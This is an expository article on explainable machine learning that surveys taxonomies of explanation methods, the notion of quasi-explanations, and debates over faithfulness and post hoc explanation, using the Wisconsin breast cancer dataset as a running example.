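# Explanations and quasi-explanations of machine-learning models

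## Machine-learning models and the kinds of explanation method

A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to data, that turns an input into a prediction. A bank's model might take an applicant's income and debts and return a probability of default, and a hospital's might take measurements of a tissue sample and return "benign" or "malignant". Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to explain to people why a model gave the output it did. Researchers have proposed many methods, but they disagree about how many of them succeed. In *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) argued that quasi-explanations dominate. A quasi-explanation describes a model in terms, such as weights and distances, that are foreign to the domain, the field in which people use the model. Judging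 this claim requires knowing what the methods are and how they differ, which a small medical example is enough to show.

### The Wisconsin data

William Wolberg, a doctor at the University of Wisconsin Hospitals in Madison, reported the cell samples of his breast-tumour patients in eight batches between January 1989 and November 1991. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992) holds the resulting 699 cases. Each case has a known diagnosis and nine features (measured properties of the input), each given as a whole number from 1 to 10. The features are clump thickness, uniformity of cell size, uniformity of cell shape, marginal adhesion, single epithelial cell size, bare nuclei (nuclei without their surrounding cytoplasm), bland chromatin (the texture of the nucleus), normal nucleoli, and mitoses (cell divisions).

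Every feature is scored from 1, the closest to benign, to 10, the most abnormal, according to *Novel Mathematical Model of Breast Cancer Diagnostics Using an Associative Pattern Classification*. The names can therefore mislead, since a 10 for "uniformity of cell size" must mean that the cells are very uneven. The bare-nuclei score is missing in 16 cases, by RDocumentation's count, and most researchers drop those. That leaves 683 complete cases, 444 benign and 239 malignant. *Non-linear Visual Knowledge Discovery with Elliptic Paired Coordinates* (2021) uses this version, as does most of what follows. A model that always answered "benign" would be right on 65% of these cases, so 65% is the baseline for judging accuracy.

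It is an easy case for explanation in one respect, because the scores are already a doctor's judgements, in words that a cell specialist uses every day. A model that works from the raw pixels of a microscope slide lacks this advantage.

Training a model on these data means adjusting the function until its predictions agree with the known diagnoses as often as possible. The trained model then returns a prediction for any nine scores. Nine features with ten values each make a billion possible inputs, and the training data contain at most 683 of them. The model's predictions for the other inputs depend on the form of the function and on how it was fitted.

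Different models can give the same output for the same inputs, so the inputs and output together do not amount to a reason. Take a patient with a clump thickness of 9 and a bland chromatin score of 8, for whom the model returns "malignant". One possible model calls every case malignant if clump thickness is above 8.5, a rule that *MAGIX* (2017) extracted from a classifier trained on these data. Another calls a case malignant if bland chromatin is above 7.5, a rule in *A Nested Genetic Algorithm for Explaining Classification Data Sets with Decision Rules* (2022). If each model used only its one rule, both would return "malignant" here, and a doctor looking at the nine scores and the answer could not tell which model had produced it. The two models would disagree about a patient with a thickness of 9 and a chromatin score of 2. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath,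 2018) makes the general point that infinitely many explanations fit any single decision, just as infinitely many functions pass through a single data point, and only one of them matches the process that produced the decision.

### Readable models and black boxes

Some models let the user see that process. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and anyone can follow a patient from the first test to the final label. Kovalerchuk and colleagues trace an invented case with the values 7, 2, 4 and 1. The third value is below 5, the second is above 0, the fourth is below 5 and the first is above 6, so the tree assigns the case to class 1. They also trace two cases from the Wisconsin data. Both are labelled "malignant", but their paths show that one is close to the thresholds on two features, so its label is less certain.

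They call such models glass boxes and include decision trees and logical rules among them. A black box is a model whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Their examples are support vector machines (which separate classes by a boundary in a space of many dimensions), random forests (many decision trees whose votes decide the outcome) and convolutional neural networks, the usual choice for images.

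The line is less sharp than the two names suggest. Size alone can move a model across it. Each condition in a fifty-condition branch of a decision tree is readable, but hardly anyone could take in the whole branch. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, therefore distinguish three levels of transparency. A model is algorithmically transparent if a user can work out by mathematical analysis how it gets from input to output. It is decomposable if, in addition, each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself, and simulatable if a person can also think the whole model through unaided. A tree with hundreds of nodes is algorithmically transparent and decomposable, but not simulatable.

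Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, go further and treat opacity as a continuous spectrum that depends on the observer. They adopt an existing distinction between two sources of opacity. A model may be too complex for any human to understand, or it may be proprietary, which no advance in mathematics can fix, because the company that built the model fully understands it but doesn't let, for example, a hospital that bought it see how it works.

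The usual reason for using a black box is accuracy. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, reports the common opinion that readable models rarely match opaque ones, along with the dissent of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that readable models can solve most problems well given enough time and expertise. Kovalerchuk and colleagues lean towards Rudin's view. On the Wisconsin data the gap is small. The random forest in *MAGIX* was close to 98% accurate. The rules in *A Nested Genetic Algorithm for Explaining Classification Data Sets with Decision Rules* cover 98.9% of the cases with 28 errors, so they are about 96% accurate on the cases they cover. There are eight rules, of the form "if bland chromatin is at most 3.5 and clump thickness at most 6.5, then benign", but a reader needs only six, because one duplicates another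 rule and one only narrows another. The two accuracy figures come from different tests, so the two-point difference is a rough guide at best. It is also weak evidence about photographs or speech, where nobody has scored nine meaningful features in advance.

### Four questions to ask of an explanation

Most taxonomies of explanation methods are based on a few questions, and it helps to illustrate them all with the same example, the patient with thick clumps and abnormal chromatin.

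An explanation of a machine-learning model can come from reading the model itself or from a separate procedure applied after training. The first kind is called "intrinsic", "inherent" or "ante hoc", more or less interchangeably, and the second is called "post hoc". *RuleMatrix* (2018) illustrates the difference with a neural network trained on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, from which the software extracts 22 rules. The rules agree with the network on 91% of cases. In the other 9%, a doctor would read a rule that leads to a different diagnosis from the network's. The network itself was right on only 79% of its training cases, so even where the rules are true of the network, they describe a mediocre classifier. A reader who took them for facts about breast cancer would be two steps away from the evidence, because the rules approximate the network and the network approximates the data. A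 reader of a decision tree is only one step away, because the tree is itself the model.

A local explanation covers a single case, such as this patient's, while a global one covers the model's behaviour over all patients. *MAGIX* argues for global explanations because the general patterns a model has learned are hard to see from justifications of single predictions, and a specialist who reads the rules together might notice that one of them rests on a quirk of the training data. The patient, however, has little use for the general pattern. Speith notes that the distinction applies to readable models too, since a person may be able to trace one classification through a very large tree without understanding the whole tree. He also mentions an intermediate level, the cohort, which here might be all patients with a bare-nuclei score of 10.

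Explanation methods differ in whether they need access to the model's internals. Many methods for neural networks use gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. Computing gradients ordinarily requires access to the network's weights, so these methods are model-specific. A model-agnostic method only submits inputs and records outputs. For example, it might lower the chromatin score from 8 to 3 and check whether the output changes from "malignant" to "benign". If the hospital has bought a closed product, it can use only model-agnostic methods.

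Finally, explanation methods differ in what they give the user, which may be a score for each feature, a picture, a rule, an example or a piece of text. An example could be an earlier patient with similar cells, or an altered version of the current patient ("with bare nuclei at 2 instead of 8 the prediction would have been benign"). These forms can overlap. A heatmap, for instance, is a picture that shows a set of scores in colour.

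The answers are independent in principle, but some tend to occur together in practice. Most methods used on microscope slides are post hoc, model-specific and local, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026). The same scheme applies to language models, where *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) classes scores for single words as local and the tracing of circuits inside the network as global, and finds that most current approaches are post hoc. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) also asks by what mechanism a method computes its result.

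A few methods come up often enough to define here. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one case. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Integrated Gradients all work back from a network's output to score parts of its input. A concept bottleneck is a network that must first predict a set of named concepts and then base its output on them. A lossless display is a drawing from which a reader can recover every original feature value. The table gives the typical member of each family, and most families have exceptions.

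| Method family | Readable or post hoc | One case or whole model | Needs the internals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short decision tree or rule list | Readable | Both | The model is the explanation | Rule |
| Linear model, read through its weights | Readable, though some dispute it | Both | The model is the explanation | Score |
| Concept bottleneck | Partly readable | Mostly one case | Yes | Scores for named concepts |
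| Scores from changed inputs (LIME, SHAP) | Post hoc | One case | Usually no | Score |
| Scores from a backward pass (Grad-CAM, LRP, Integrated Gradients) | Post hoc | One case | Yes | Score, usually drawn as a picture |
| Rules or a tree extracted from a black box | Post hoc | Whole model | Usually no | Rule |
| Counterfactual case (the input, altered until the output changes) | Post hoc | One case | Usually no | Example |
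| Influential training cases | Post hoc | One case | Usually yes | Example |
| Lossless display with rules found in it | Readable | Both | The model is the explanation | Picture and rule |
| Explanation written by a language model | Post hoc | Usually one case | No | Text |

Kovalerchuk and colleagues dispute the second row, arguing that a linear model is not readable when its features measure different kinds of things.

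### The divisions in the 2020 survey

Kovalerchuk and colleagues also distinguish between internally and externally interpreted models. An internally interpreted model has no separate explanation model; its own parts, such as the tests in a decision tree, serve as the explanation. An externally interpreted model pairs a predictor with a separate explanation model, which explains predictions in terms of the inputs but leaves the predictor's structure uninterpreted. A bare list of the most important features is an external explanation in this sense, as is a decision tree fitted to a neural network's outputs.

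This is close to the distinction between readable models and post hoc explanation, but it adds an objection. The fitted tree is an interpolation. Someone generates inputs, collects the network's answers and fits the tree to those pairs. If a new patient has a combination of scores unlike any in the set, nothing guarantees that the tree agrees with the network, and its prediction and explanation may both fail to apply to the network. The 9% disagreement in *RuleMatrix* gives an idea of the size of the problem on ordinary cases. It could well be worse on unusual ones, where a doctor would most want an explanation.

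They also divide interpretations into explicit and implicit ones. Trees and rules are explicit. The reader must complete an implicit interpretation using knowledge of the domain. Their example is a heatmap over a photograph of a boat, where the highlighted pixels cover the mast. A person sees a mast and is satisfied, but the concept "mast" comes from the viewer, not the heatmap. A radiologist who cannot match the highlighted pixels to a tumour learns nothing from them.

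The two divisions are independent, because whether an explanation is part of the model doesn't determine whether it is intelligible. Rules extracted from a network are external but explicit. Attention weights are numbers that a network computes as it runs to set how much each part of the input counts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* classifies them as intrinsic because they belong to the model's own computation, but they leave the reader with as much to interpret as a heatmap does.

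The survey's third scheme is about pictures, which Kovalerchuk and colleagues sort by the work they do:

1. They can show an existing model. Heatmaps belong here.
2. They can show the process that built the model, for instance the search through its possible settings.
3. They can help someone find a new interpretation of an existing model.
4. They can help someone find a new model that is interpretable from the start.

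The first two uses communicate what somebody already has. The other two are for discovery, which the survey considers harder and more rewarding, and it advocates the fourth. *Non-linear Visual Knowledge Discovery with Elliptic Paired Coordinates* applies this fourth use to the Wisconsin data. The software draws each patient as a figure in the plane and searches the drawing for rectangles through which mostly one class passes. Five such rectangles, used as rules, cover 96.34% of the cases with a precision of 95.13% (the share of cases under a rule that belong to the class it names). The rules do not explain a separate black-box model, so there is no such model for them to misrepresent. The search was automatic, however. In the same experiment, a person looking for rules by eye needed twice as many rectangles, and larger ones.

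### Where the taxonomies disagree

The vocabulary is unsettled. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions on how "interpretable" relates to "explainable". Some authors hold that a model has to be interpretable before it can be explainable, others hold that explainability implies interpretability but not the reverse, and a third group uses the words interchangeably. The meaning of "transparent" is also disputed. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define a transparent model as one that is understandable by itself. Speith objects that a deep neural network whose weights can all be inspected is transparent in the ordinary sense of the word, even though nobody understands it.

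Some of the confusion is only about names. Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain or discuss taxonomies, and found LIME under "surrogate model" in one, "explanation by simplification" in another and "feature importance" in a third. All three labels are correct. The first two both refer to a simpler model that stands in for the black box, and the third describes what the user reads off that simpler model.

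Taxonomies can also appear to contradict each other. One classes Integrated Gradients as a gradient-based method and DeepLIFT, a related technique, as a method that perturbs the input, while another does the reverse. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients over a series of artificial inputs between a reference case and the real one. It therefore uses both gradients and altered inputs, and a scheme that allows only one label per method forces an arbitrary choice. Speith argues that taxonomists sort by different criteria, some by how a method works and some by what it produces, and that a popular mixed approach treats "visual", "local", "feature relevance" and "simplification" as if they were mutually exclusive. The six post hoc types in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (text, visual, local, example, simplification, feature relevance) have this fault. "Local" and "visual" describe different properties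 of an explanation, and LIME fits at least four of the six types.

He proposes keeping the questions separate and allowing a method several answers to each, as the table above does. Zhong thinks this is still incomplete for hybrid methods, such as a counterfactual search guided by feature scores, because several labels apply at once and none shows which step feeds into which. Zhong proposes describing each method as an ordered set of operations, along with its evidence and assumptions. He adds that describing a method this way does not establish that its explanation is faithful or that anybody understood it.

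Sheh and Monteath, whose 2018 paper went online again in February 2026, would sort explanations by source, depth and scope. Source is the familiar split: an explanation is introspective if it comes from the process that made the decision, and a post hoc rationalisation otherwise. Scope separates justifying a particular decision from teaching the user about the model more widely. Depth is the useful addition, and the Wisconsin patient makes it concrete:

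- "Clump thickness and bland chromatin mattered" identifies the features and stops there.
- "Clump thickness was above 8.5" also gives the use the model made of a feature.
- An account of which training cases led the model to put its threshold at 8.5 explains the model itself.

The standard four questions cannot distinguish the first statement from the second when both are local and post hoc, although a doctor could check only the second against a textbook. Sheh and Monteath suggest that much of the disagreement over whether neural networks are explainable arises because people who expect only the first kind of statement say yes and the rest say no. They place decision trees and rule learners, which can support every combination in their scheme, at the other extreme. They thought researchers at the time had largely forgotten explanations that go back to the training data. They also warn that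 users may be unable to tell an introspective explanation from a rationalisation, a distinction that matters most to people who have to correct a fault or assign responsibility for one.

*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by what their inventors took an explanation to be, which none of these schemes records. It puts four methods in different philosophical camps, although all four pass gradients or similar quantities back through a network and produce a heatmap. Plain gradients go with the view that the explanation exists in the model and one can simply compute it. Grad-CAM's inventors assumed that an explanation exists but judged theirs relative to a task, by how well it located objects. LRP defines an explanation as a set of terms that add up to roughly the model's output, and the original evidence for the method was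 largely how its heatmaps looked to people. Integrated Gradients explains an input's difference from a reference input, not the input in isolation.

If this is right, some published comparisons of heatmap methods test one method by a standard that its inventors never accepted. But the classification is debatable. Mattioli and colleagues classify the reasoning in the original papers, and they concede that later work may justify a method on other grounds. They count visual comparison as central for LRP but incidental for SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. DeepLIFT's classification changes once it becomes part of SHAP, because the reference inputs then come from the training data.

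Whatever their philosophical view, anyone who explains the model's output for the Wisconsin patient by comparison has to choose what to compare her with. They could use the most benign possible case, with 1 on every feature, or the average of the 683 cases. Software often defaults to zero on every feature, but these scales begin at 1, so no such patient can exist. Each choice can give the nine features different scores for the same patient and the same model.

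## What separates an explanation from a quasi-explanation

Kovalerchuk and colleagues start with a confusion in the vocabulary. "Explainable", "interpretable" and "comprehensible" mean that somebody could explain a model, even if nobody has. They illustrate the difference with a rule like those on a branch of a decision tree: if x1 is above 5, x2 is below 7 and x3 is above 10, the case belongs to class 1.

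Suppose the rule holds on both the training data and an independent test set, and its three features are meaningful in the field, such as three laboratory values. A doctor can read the rule, apply it to her next patient and usually be right. She may still not know why those three limits are associated with the disease, because nothing she knows about physiology accounts for them. In the survey's terms, the rule is explainable but not yet explained.

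The survey draws a comparison with Kepler's laws, published between 1609 and 1619, which put the planets on ellipses with the Sun at one focus and tie the square of a planet's period to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. The laws were clear, accurate and usable, but nobody knew why they held until Newton derived them from gravitation about seventy years later. In *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) trace the distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing why to Aristotle. They also point out that some scientists have refused to ask why. Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem judged physical theories by how well they describe, and a follower of theirs would be content with the rule about x1, x2 and x3 as it stands.

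The survey's three definitions are these:

- A model is **explained** if a domain expert accepts it on two grounds, evidence that it is accurate enough and domain knowledge that goes beyond the dataset.
- A model is **explainable** if the expert understands it and knows how to apply it to new cases, but does not yet see it as consistent with domain knowledge, or as causal.
- A model is **quasi-explainable** if the statements that explain it contain terms foreign to the domain, such as distances, weights and hidden layers.

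Kovalerchuk and colleagues regard quasi-explanations as a stage on the way to something better, and do not want researchers to give them up. They also describe how an explainable model can become an explained one. In a radiology project from 2001, a radiologist wrote classification rules using ordinary professional terms such as "high" and "large". Separately, software derived rules from the data, with a numerical threshold between "large" and "small". The radiologist then compared the two sets and confirmed or rejected the rules from the data. This takes expert time and is only as good as the radiologist's own rules, but it gives the expert a concrete procedure for deciding whether to accept a model's rules.

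### Three tests under one name

These definitions conflate three questions: whether the explanation is in domain terms, whether it is faithful (true of what the model computes), and whether domain knowledge supports it. An explanation can pass one test and fail another. The table shows this mostly with invented explanations for the Wisconsin patient whose clump thickness is 9 and whose bland chromatin score is 8. Unless a row describes a different model, the model's only rule is to return "malignant" when clump thickness is above 8.5.

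| Explanation offered | In domain terms? | Faithful? | Supported by domain knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clump thickness is above 8.5" | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the exact limit comes only from the data |
| "Bland chromatin is above 7.5" | Yes | No | Yes, with the same reservation |
| "Mitoses are below 2", for a model that learned this because somebody reversed the scale in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
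| The rule about x1, x2 and x3, for a model that consists of that rule | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Every weight and intermediate value in a neural network that returns "malignant" | No | Yes | A doctor cannot tell |
| The weights of a linear model that imitates the network on most cases | No | Partly | A doctor cannot tell |

The definition of a quasi-explanation covers only the first of the three tests, and the definition of "explained" adds the third. Neither includes faithfulness, probably because the survey is defining explained *models*, such as trees and rules, where the explanation and the model are the same thing. The omission matters when the explanation is separate from the model. For example, the statement about chromatin would satisfy most doctors even though it is false.

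In their survey, Kovalerchuk and colleagues borrow the term "soundness" for an explanation's agreement with how the model works. They say medicine needs soundness, while software that reads laser-printed text can do without it as long as it reads accurately. They also count a decision tree extracted from a neural network as a possible quasi-explanation because it doesn't fully match the network, even though the tree may contain no terms foreign to the domain. "Quasi-explanation" therefore covers two different faults, foreign vocabulary and disagreement with the model. Fixing one can worsen the other, because translating a network's arithmetic into a doctor's language usually means leaving some of the arithmetic out.

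The survey also gives two definitions of "explainable" that do not quite match. One requires that the expert understand the model, the other that the model contain only domain terms. Under the second, even a fifty-condition branch about cell size and chromatin would be explainable. The first is better, and the survey cites a way to measure understanding by letting people study a rule briefly, taking it away, and counting how many new cases they classify correctly.

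### Truth and persuasion

Philosophers of science have traditionally required that both the explaining statement and the statement it explains be true. The survey leaves out this condition, which Páez (2020) calls factivity in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Without it, we would have to count Ptolemy's astronomy as an explanation of the planets' motion and the phlogiston theory as an explanation of fire.

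Páez argues that explanations of opaque models cannot meet the condition, because a true explanation requires access to the inner workings of the thing explained or to its whole causal or statistical context. Deep neural networks do not allow that access, since someone who inspects a network's training data, weights and structure still cannot trace a particular mistake to a particular path through its layers. He concludes that researchers should aim for understanding instead of explanation, because understanding is compatible with some falsehood.

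A model's opacity does not rule out true explanations of it, only complete ones that are short enough to grasp. To say otherwise seems to confuse truth with intelligibility. Anyone who has the weights can calculate, step by step, how a network got from nine scores to "malignant", and every step will be true. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, discuss a proposal of this kind. It treats the network's configuration as a law and the input as the starting conditions, and deduces the output from the two, much as one deduces the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network is anything like a law, and they add that the proposal has little to do with how people in the field explain models. Still, the deduction would satisfy factivity, even though no reader could follow it.

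Computer scientists mostly use other terms for this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithful explanations, which accurately describe the model's reasoning, with plausible ones, which convince people whether or not they are accurate. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, that may be the worst possible case, worse than no explanation at all. One common technique risks this outcome by training a separate text generator on explanations that people have written. The generator learns to produce the sort of reasons people give, but nothing ensures that those reasons match the model's.

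An explanation can be useful without being faithful. For example, a system could explain a model's output by highlighting random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, follow the model when they saw them, and make better decisions than they would have made without the highlighting. Yet everything the highlighting told them about the model would be false. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. An expert's approval is not evidence either, because a person who could see that an explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

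That is a problem for the survey, because "explained" there depends on what an expert accepts, and acceptance measures plausibility. This does little harm for a decision tree, because there is no second model to misrepresent. But when a method's inventors call it inherently interpretable, Jacovi and Goldberg treat that as a claim somebody has to verify. Researchers once called attention weights inherently interpretable, and later studies cast doubt on whether those weights show how a network reaches its output.

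Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, calls an explanation good to the extent that the audience can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, the explanation is reasonably accurate about the model's workings, and the audience's right answers are not luck. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a scientific paper on chromosome 21 correctly explains Down's syndrome but is no use to a small child who asks why his brother has it. Trust alone is not enough either, because oncologists could be hypnotised into trusting a model. Most of the dispute over post hoc methods is about how much inaccuracy "reasonably" allows.

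### The case against post hoc explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against relying on separate explanations of black-box models for high-stakes decisions, because such an explanation "must be wrong" somewhere. If it matched the black box perfectly, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong about one case in ten, and a user who cannot tell whether her case is one of them has no good reason to trust the explanation or the model behind it.

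Rudin also argues that an explanation model can agree with the original almost everywhere and still misdescribe how it works. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly, but race is correlated with both in the data. An explanation model could therefore reproduce the predictions well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the original contains no such rule. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores and concluded that they depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation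 with those two factors. She would rather call the output of such methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations.

Her case also depends on her view that readable models can usually replace black boxes, particularly when the features are meaningful. On a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Performance improved more when people could read the results, because they then found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

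The claim that an explanation "must be wrong" holds only for a second model that is meant to cover everything the first one covers. A narrower statement can be entirely true and still not replace the model. For example, anyone can run the network to check the statement "With bare nuclei at 2 instead of 8, the network would have returned 'benign'". The abductive explanations that Mattioli and colleagues describe are another example. Each one is a minimal set of feature values that logical methods can guarantee is sufficient for the model's prediction. If a thickness of 9 and a chromatin score of 8 guarantee "malignant" whatever the other seven scores are, then saying so is true of the network, but a hospital could not diagnose its patients with that statement alone. Rudin's example about race still stands, because it concerns explanations that misidentify the features a model uses.

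In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (February 2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues go further than Rudin and call explainable AI itself paradoxical. Deep explanations describe a complex model accurately but overwhelm most users. Superficial ones are easy to follow, but they omit or falsify what the model does and leave people believing that they understand it. So an explanation cannot be both accurate and intelligible. The argument applies only to post hoc explanations of complex models, given to users so that they know how far to trust the output. It does not cover models that are readable from the start, and Afroogh and colleagues accept that the same tools can help developers find faults.

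Afroogh and colleagues also give a formal version of the argument. Call the black box M1 and the simpler model that explains it M2. If M2 matches M1 completely and faithfully, M1 is no longer a black box and M2 is superfluous. If it does not, the relation between the two models is itself opaque, and explaining it requires a third model, M3. The same problem arises for M3, and so on without end. Afroogh and colleagues compare this to Russell's paradox in set theory.

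The first half repeats Rudin's argument. The second half makes the doubtful assumption that a partial explanation is useless until somebody has explained in what way it is partial. A walker can use a map that leaves out the fences without a second map showing where the first is incomplete. A measurement, such as agreement on 91% of cases, can also describe how M2 relates to M1 without adding another model that needs explaining. Part of the conclusion is also built into the definitions, since the glossary describes the second model as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

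A trade-off describes the situation better than a paradox. Schuster and Boge take one formulation from the researcher Anders Søgaard, who treats the choice of an explanation as a minimisation problem. For a model M, one looks for the explanation E that makes

D(E, M) + λ|E|

as small as possible. Here D(E, M) measures how far the explanation departs from the model, |E| is the explanation's length, and λ is the weight that the reader puts on brevity. An engineer hunting for a fault would set λ low, and a patient would set it high. Whether any E is both short enough and close enough to the model depends on the model, and on the reader. For a classifier with nine meaningful scores there may well be one. For a large network that reads raw pixels there may not, and for such a network Afroogh and colleagues could be right in practice even though the general argument fails.

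*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, reports the same tension: users can find explanations taken from a model's internals opaque or arbitrary, while the explanations they find helpful may be only loosely connected to what the model did. It treats this as a problem for designers to work on, which fits a trade-off between faithfulness and helpfulness better than the impossibility of having both.

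### Useful falsehoods

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that a partly false explanation can still explain, which matters if every short explanation of a complex model is partly false. He reconstructs the objection to post hoc methods as three premises: the explanation model computes a different function from the black box, it sometimes gives different answers, and anything with both defects probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because good scientific models have the same two defects.

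His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T through a constant R. The law falsely assumes that the molecules don't interact, and it is inaccurate at high pressure, where the more complicated van der Waals equation does better. Yet a student who learns the law comes to understand something new about gases. Biologists use more drastic simplifications to explain how vampire bats could have evolved to feed other bats that have failed to find blood. Their model assumes that the population is infinite, reproduction is asexual and the bats always meet in pairs.

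Philosophers call such deliberate distortions idealisations. Fleisher lists three benefits that help distinguish them from plain mistakes: they make a model simple enough to follow, mark the factors that make no difference, and isolate one causal pattern among many. He argues that LIME's linear models offer all three. Páez makes a similar argument using a subway map, which misrepresents the distances and tunnels but must show the lines, stations and interchanges correctly. He adds that an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge fell down clearly understands the collapse, even though Newton's theory is strictly false.

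In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) accepts that falsehood alone is not the problem, but doubts that these particular falsehoods are harmless. To save computation, a Dutch health institute's 2021 model of nitrogen pollution let nitrogen from roads travel only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the simplification. Unlike the distortion in the ideal gas law, which barely affects the result under ordinary conditions, this one changed the answer.

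Sullivan turns this into tests. Let b be the black box and e the explanation model. The first test, *map*, requires the two to give the same output for every input:

b(x) = e(x) for all x.

The second, *elimination*, looks at the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If X is the full set of features and Iₑ the supposedly irrelevant ones, then removing any group Y of them must leave the black box's output unchanged:

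b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y within Iₑ.

The Wisconsin patient shows why the second test is needed. The model's only rule concerns clump thickness, and the explanation is "bland chromatin is above 7.5". Both give "malignant" for this patient, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal that the explanation wrongly treats clump thickness as irrelevant. Lowering clump thickness from 9 to 3 changes the model's answer to "benign", so the explanation fails the second test. The explanation "clump thickness is above 8.5" passes because changing any of the 255 possible groups of the other eight scores makes no difference to the model's answer. Removing a score means giving it another value, so the test still depends on what the patient is compared with.

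Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP fall short of these standards. In one comparison, the best method of this kind reached nearly 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers had hidden a model's most important feature from both methods, which suggests that neither reliably passes *elimination*. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests *elimination* directly, but Jacovi and Goldberg had already described a similar test, in which researchers erase the words that an explanation ranks lowest and check that the model's output stays the same. This is weaker than trying every group of features, but much more practical.

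*Map* may be too strict, since the gas law would fail it too. Sullivan considers a version that only requires agreement above some probability, and suspects that even 0.8 would be too low for a causal claim. Her point about audiences separates the gas law from LIME explanations more convincingly. Physicists know roughly where the gas law stops working, while a loan applicant who reads a LIME explanation usually has no idea where it does. Páez likewise requires an explanatory model's limits to be disclosed. Disclosure is also the best answer to Rudin's 90% argument, because an explanation that is wrong in one case out of ten does much less damage if its users know which cases those are.

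*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) takes a middle position. Post hoc methods can give people what philosophers call objectual understanding, a grasp of how the items in a subject are connected, even if only statistically, but they cannot give explanatory understanding of the opaque model. On this view, a doctor might learn from LIME that a network's output tends to rise with clump thickness, but she would be wrong to think she had learned why it returned "malignant" for her patient. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat the question as a matter of degree. They expect that critics will always find some input on which a method fails, and propose asking instead for which tasks and kinds of input it is faithful enough to use.

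Schuster and Boge propose two criteria that do not require knowing the correct explanation, because there is usually nothing to check an explanation against. The first, *explanatory robustness*, requires different methods to produce the same explanation in comparable circumstances. This idea comes from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". The second, *explanation method robustness*, requires a single method to produce consistent explanations for related cases. They give the second criterion priority because several methods can agree and all be wrong.

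Both criteria are better for identifying bad methods than for confirming good ones. Agreement is evidence only if the methods' errors are independent, as Levins's "lies" must be, and often they aren't. LIME and SHAP both alter inputs and record the model's outputs, so they can easily share an error. A method that ignored the model and always named clump thickness as the most important feature would be perfectly consistent, and two such methods would always agree. Two methods can also disagree and both be correct, if they compare a patient with different reference cases and so answer different questions.

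### Where the survey's definitions run into trouble

Under the survey's definition of "explained", nobody can ever explain a faulty model, because a true explanation will contradict domain knowledge and no expert will accept the model. Yet people most need true explanations of faulty models. In a hypothetical case from Kim, a bank's model rejects a black applicant for a mortgage, and the applicant suspects discrimination. The bank submits ten fake applications from equally qualified people, five white and five black. The model accepts all five white applicants and two of the black ones. Further investigation shows that it has linked African American names to postcodes with high poverty. This explanation is in plain language, is true of the model, and lets the applicant work out what would have happened under a different name, even though nobody should accept the model.

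The trouble comes from using one word for two tasks. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) separates explaining why a behaviour occurred from justifying it as correct. The survey's "explained" falls under justification, and "accepted" would have been clearer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the same distinction that a method has to be able to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, so researchers should not judge its faithfulness by comparing its output with the reasons people would have given.

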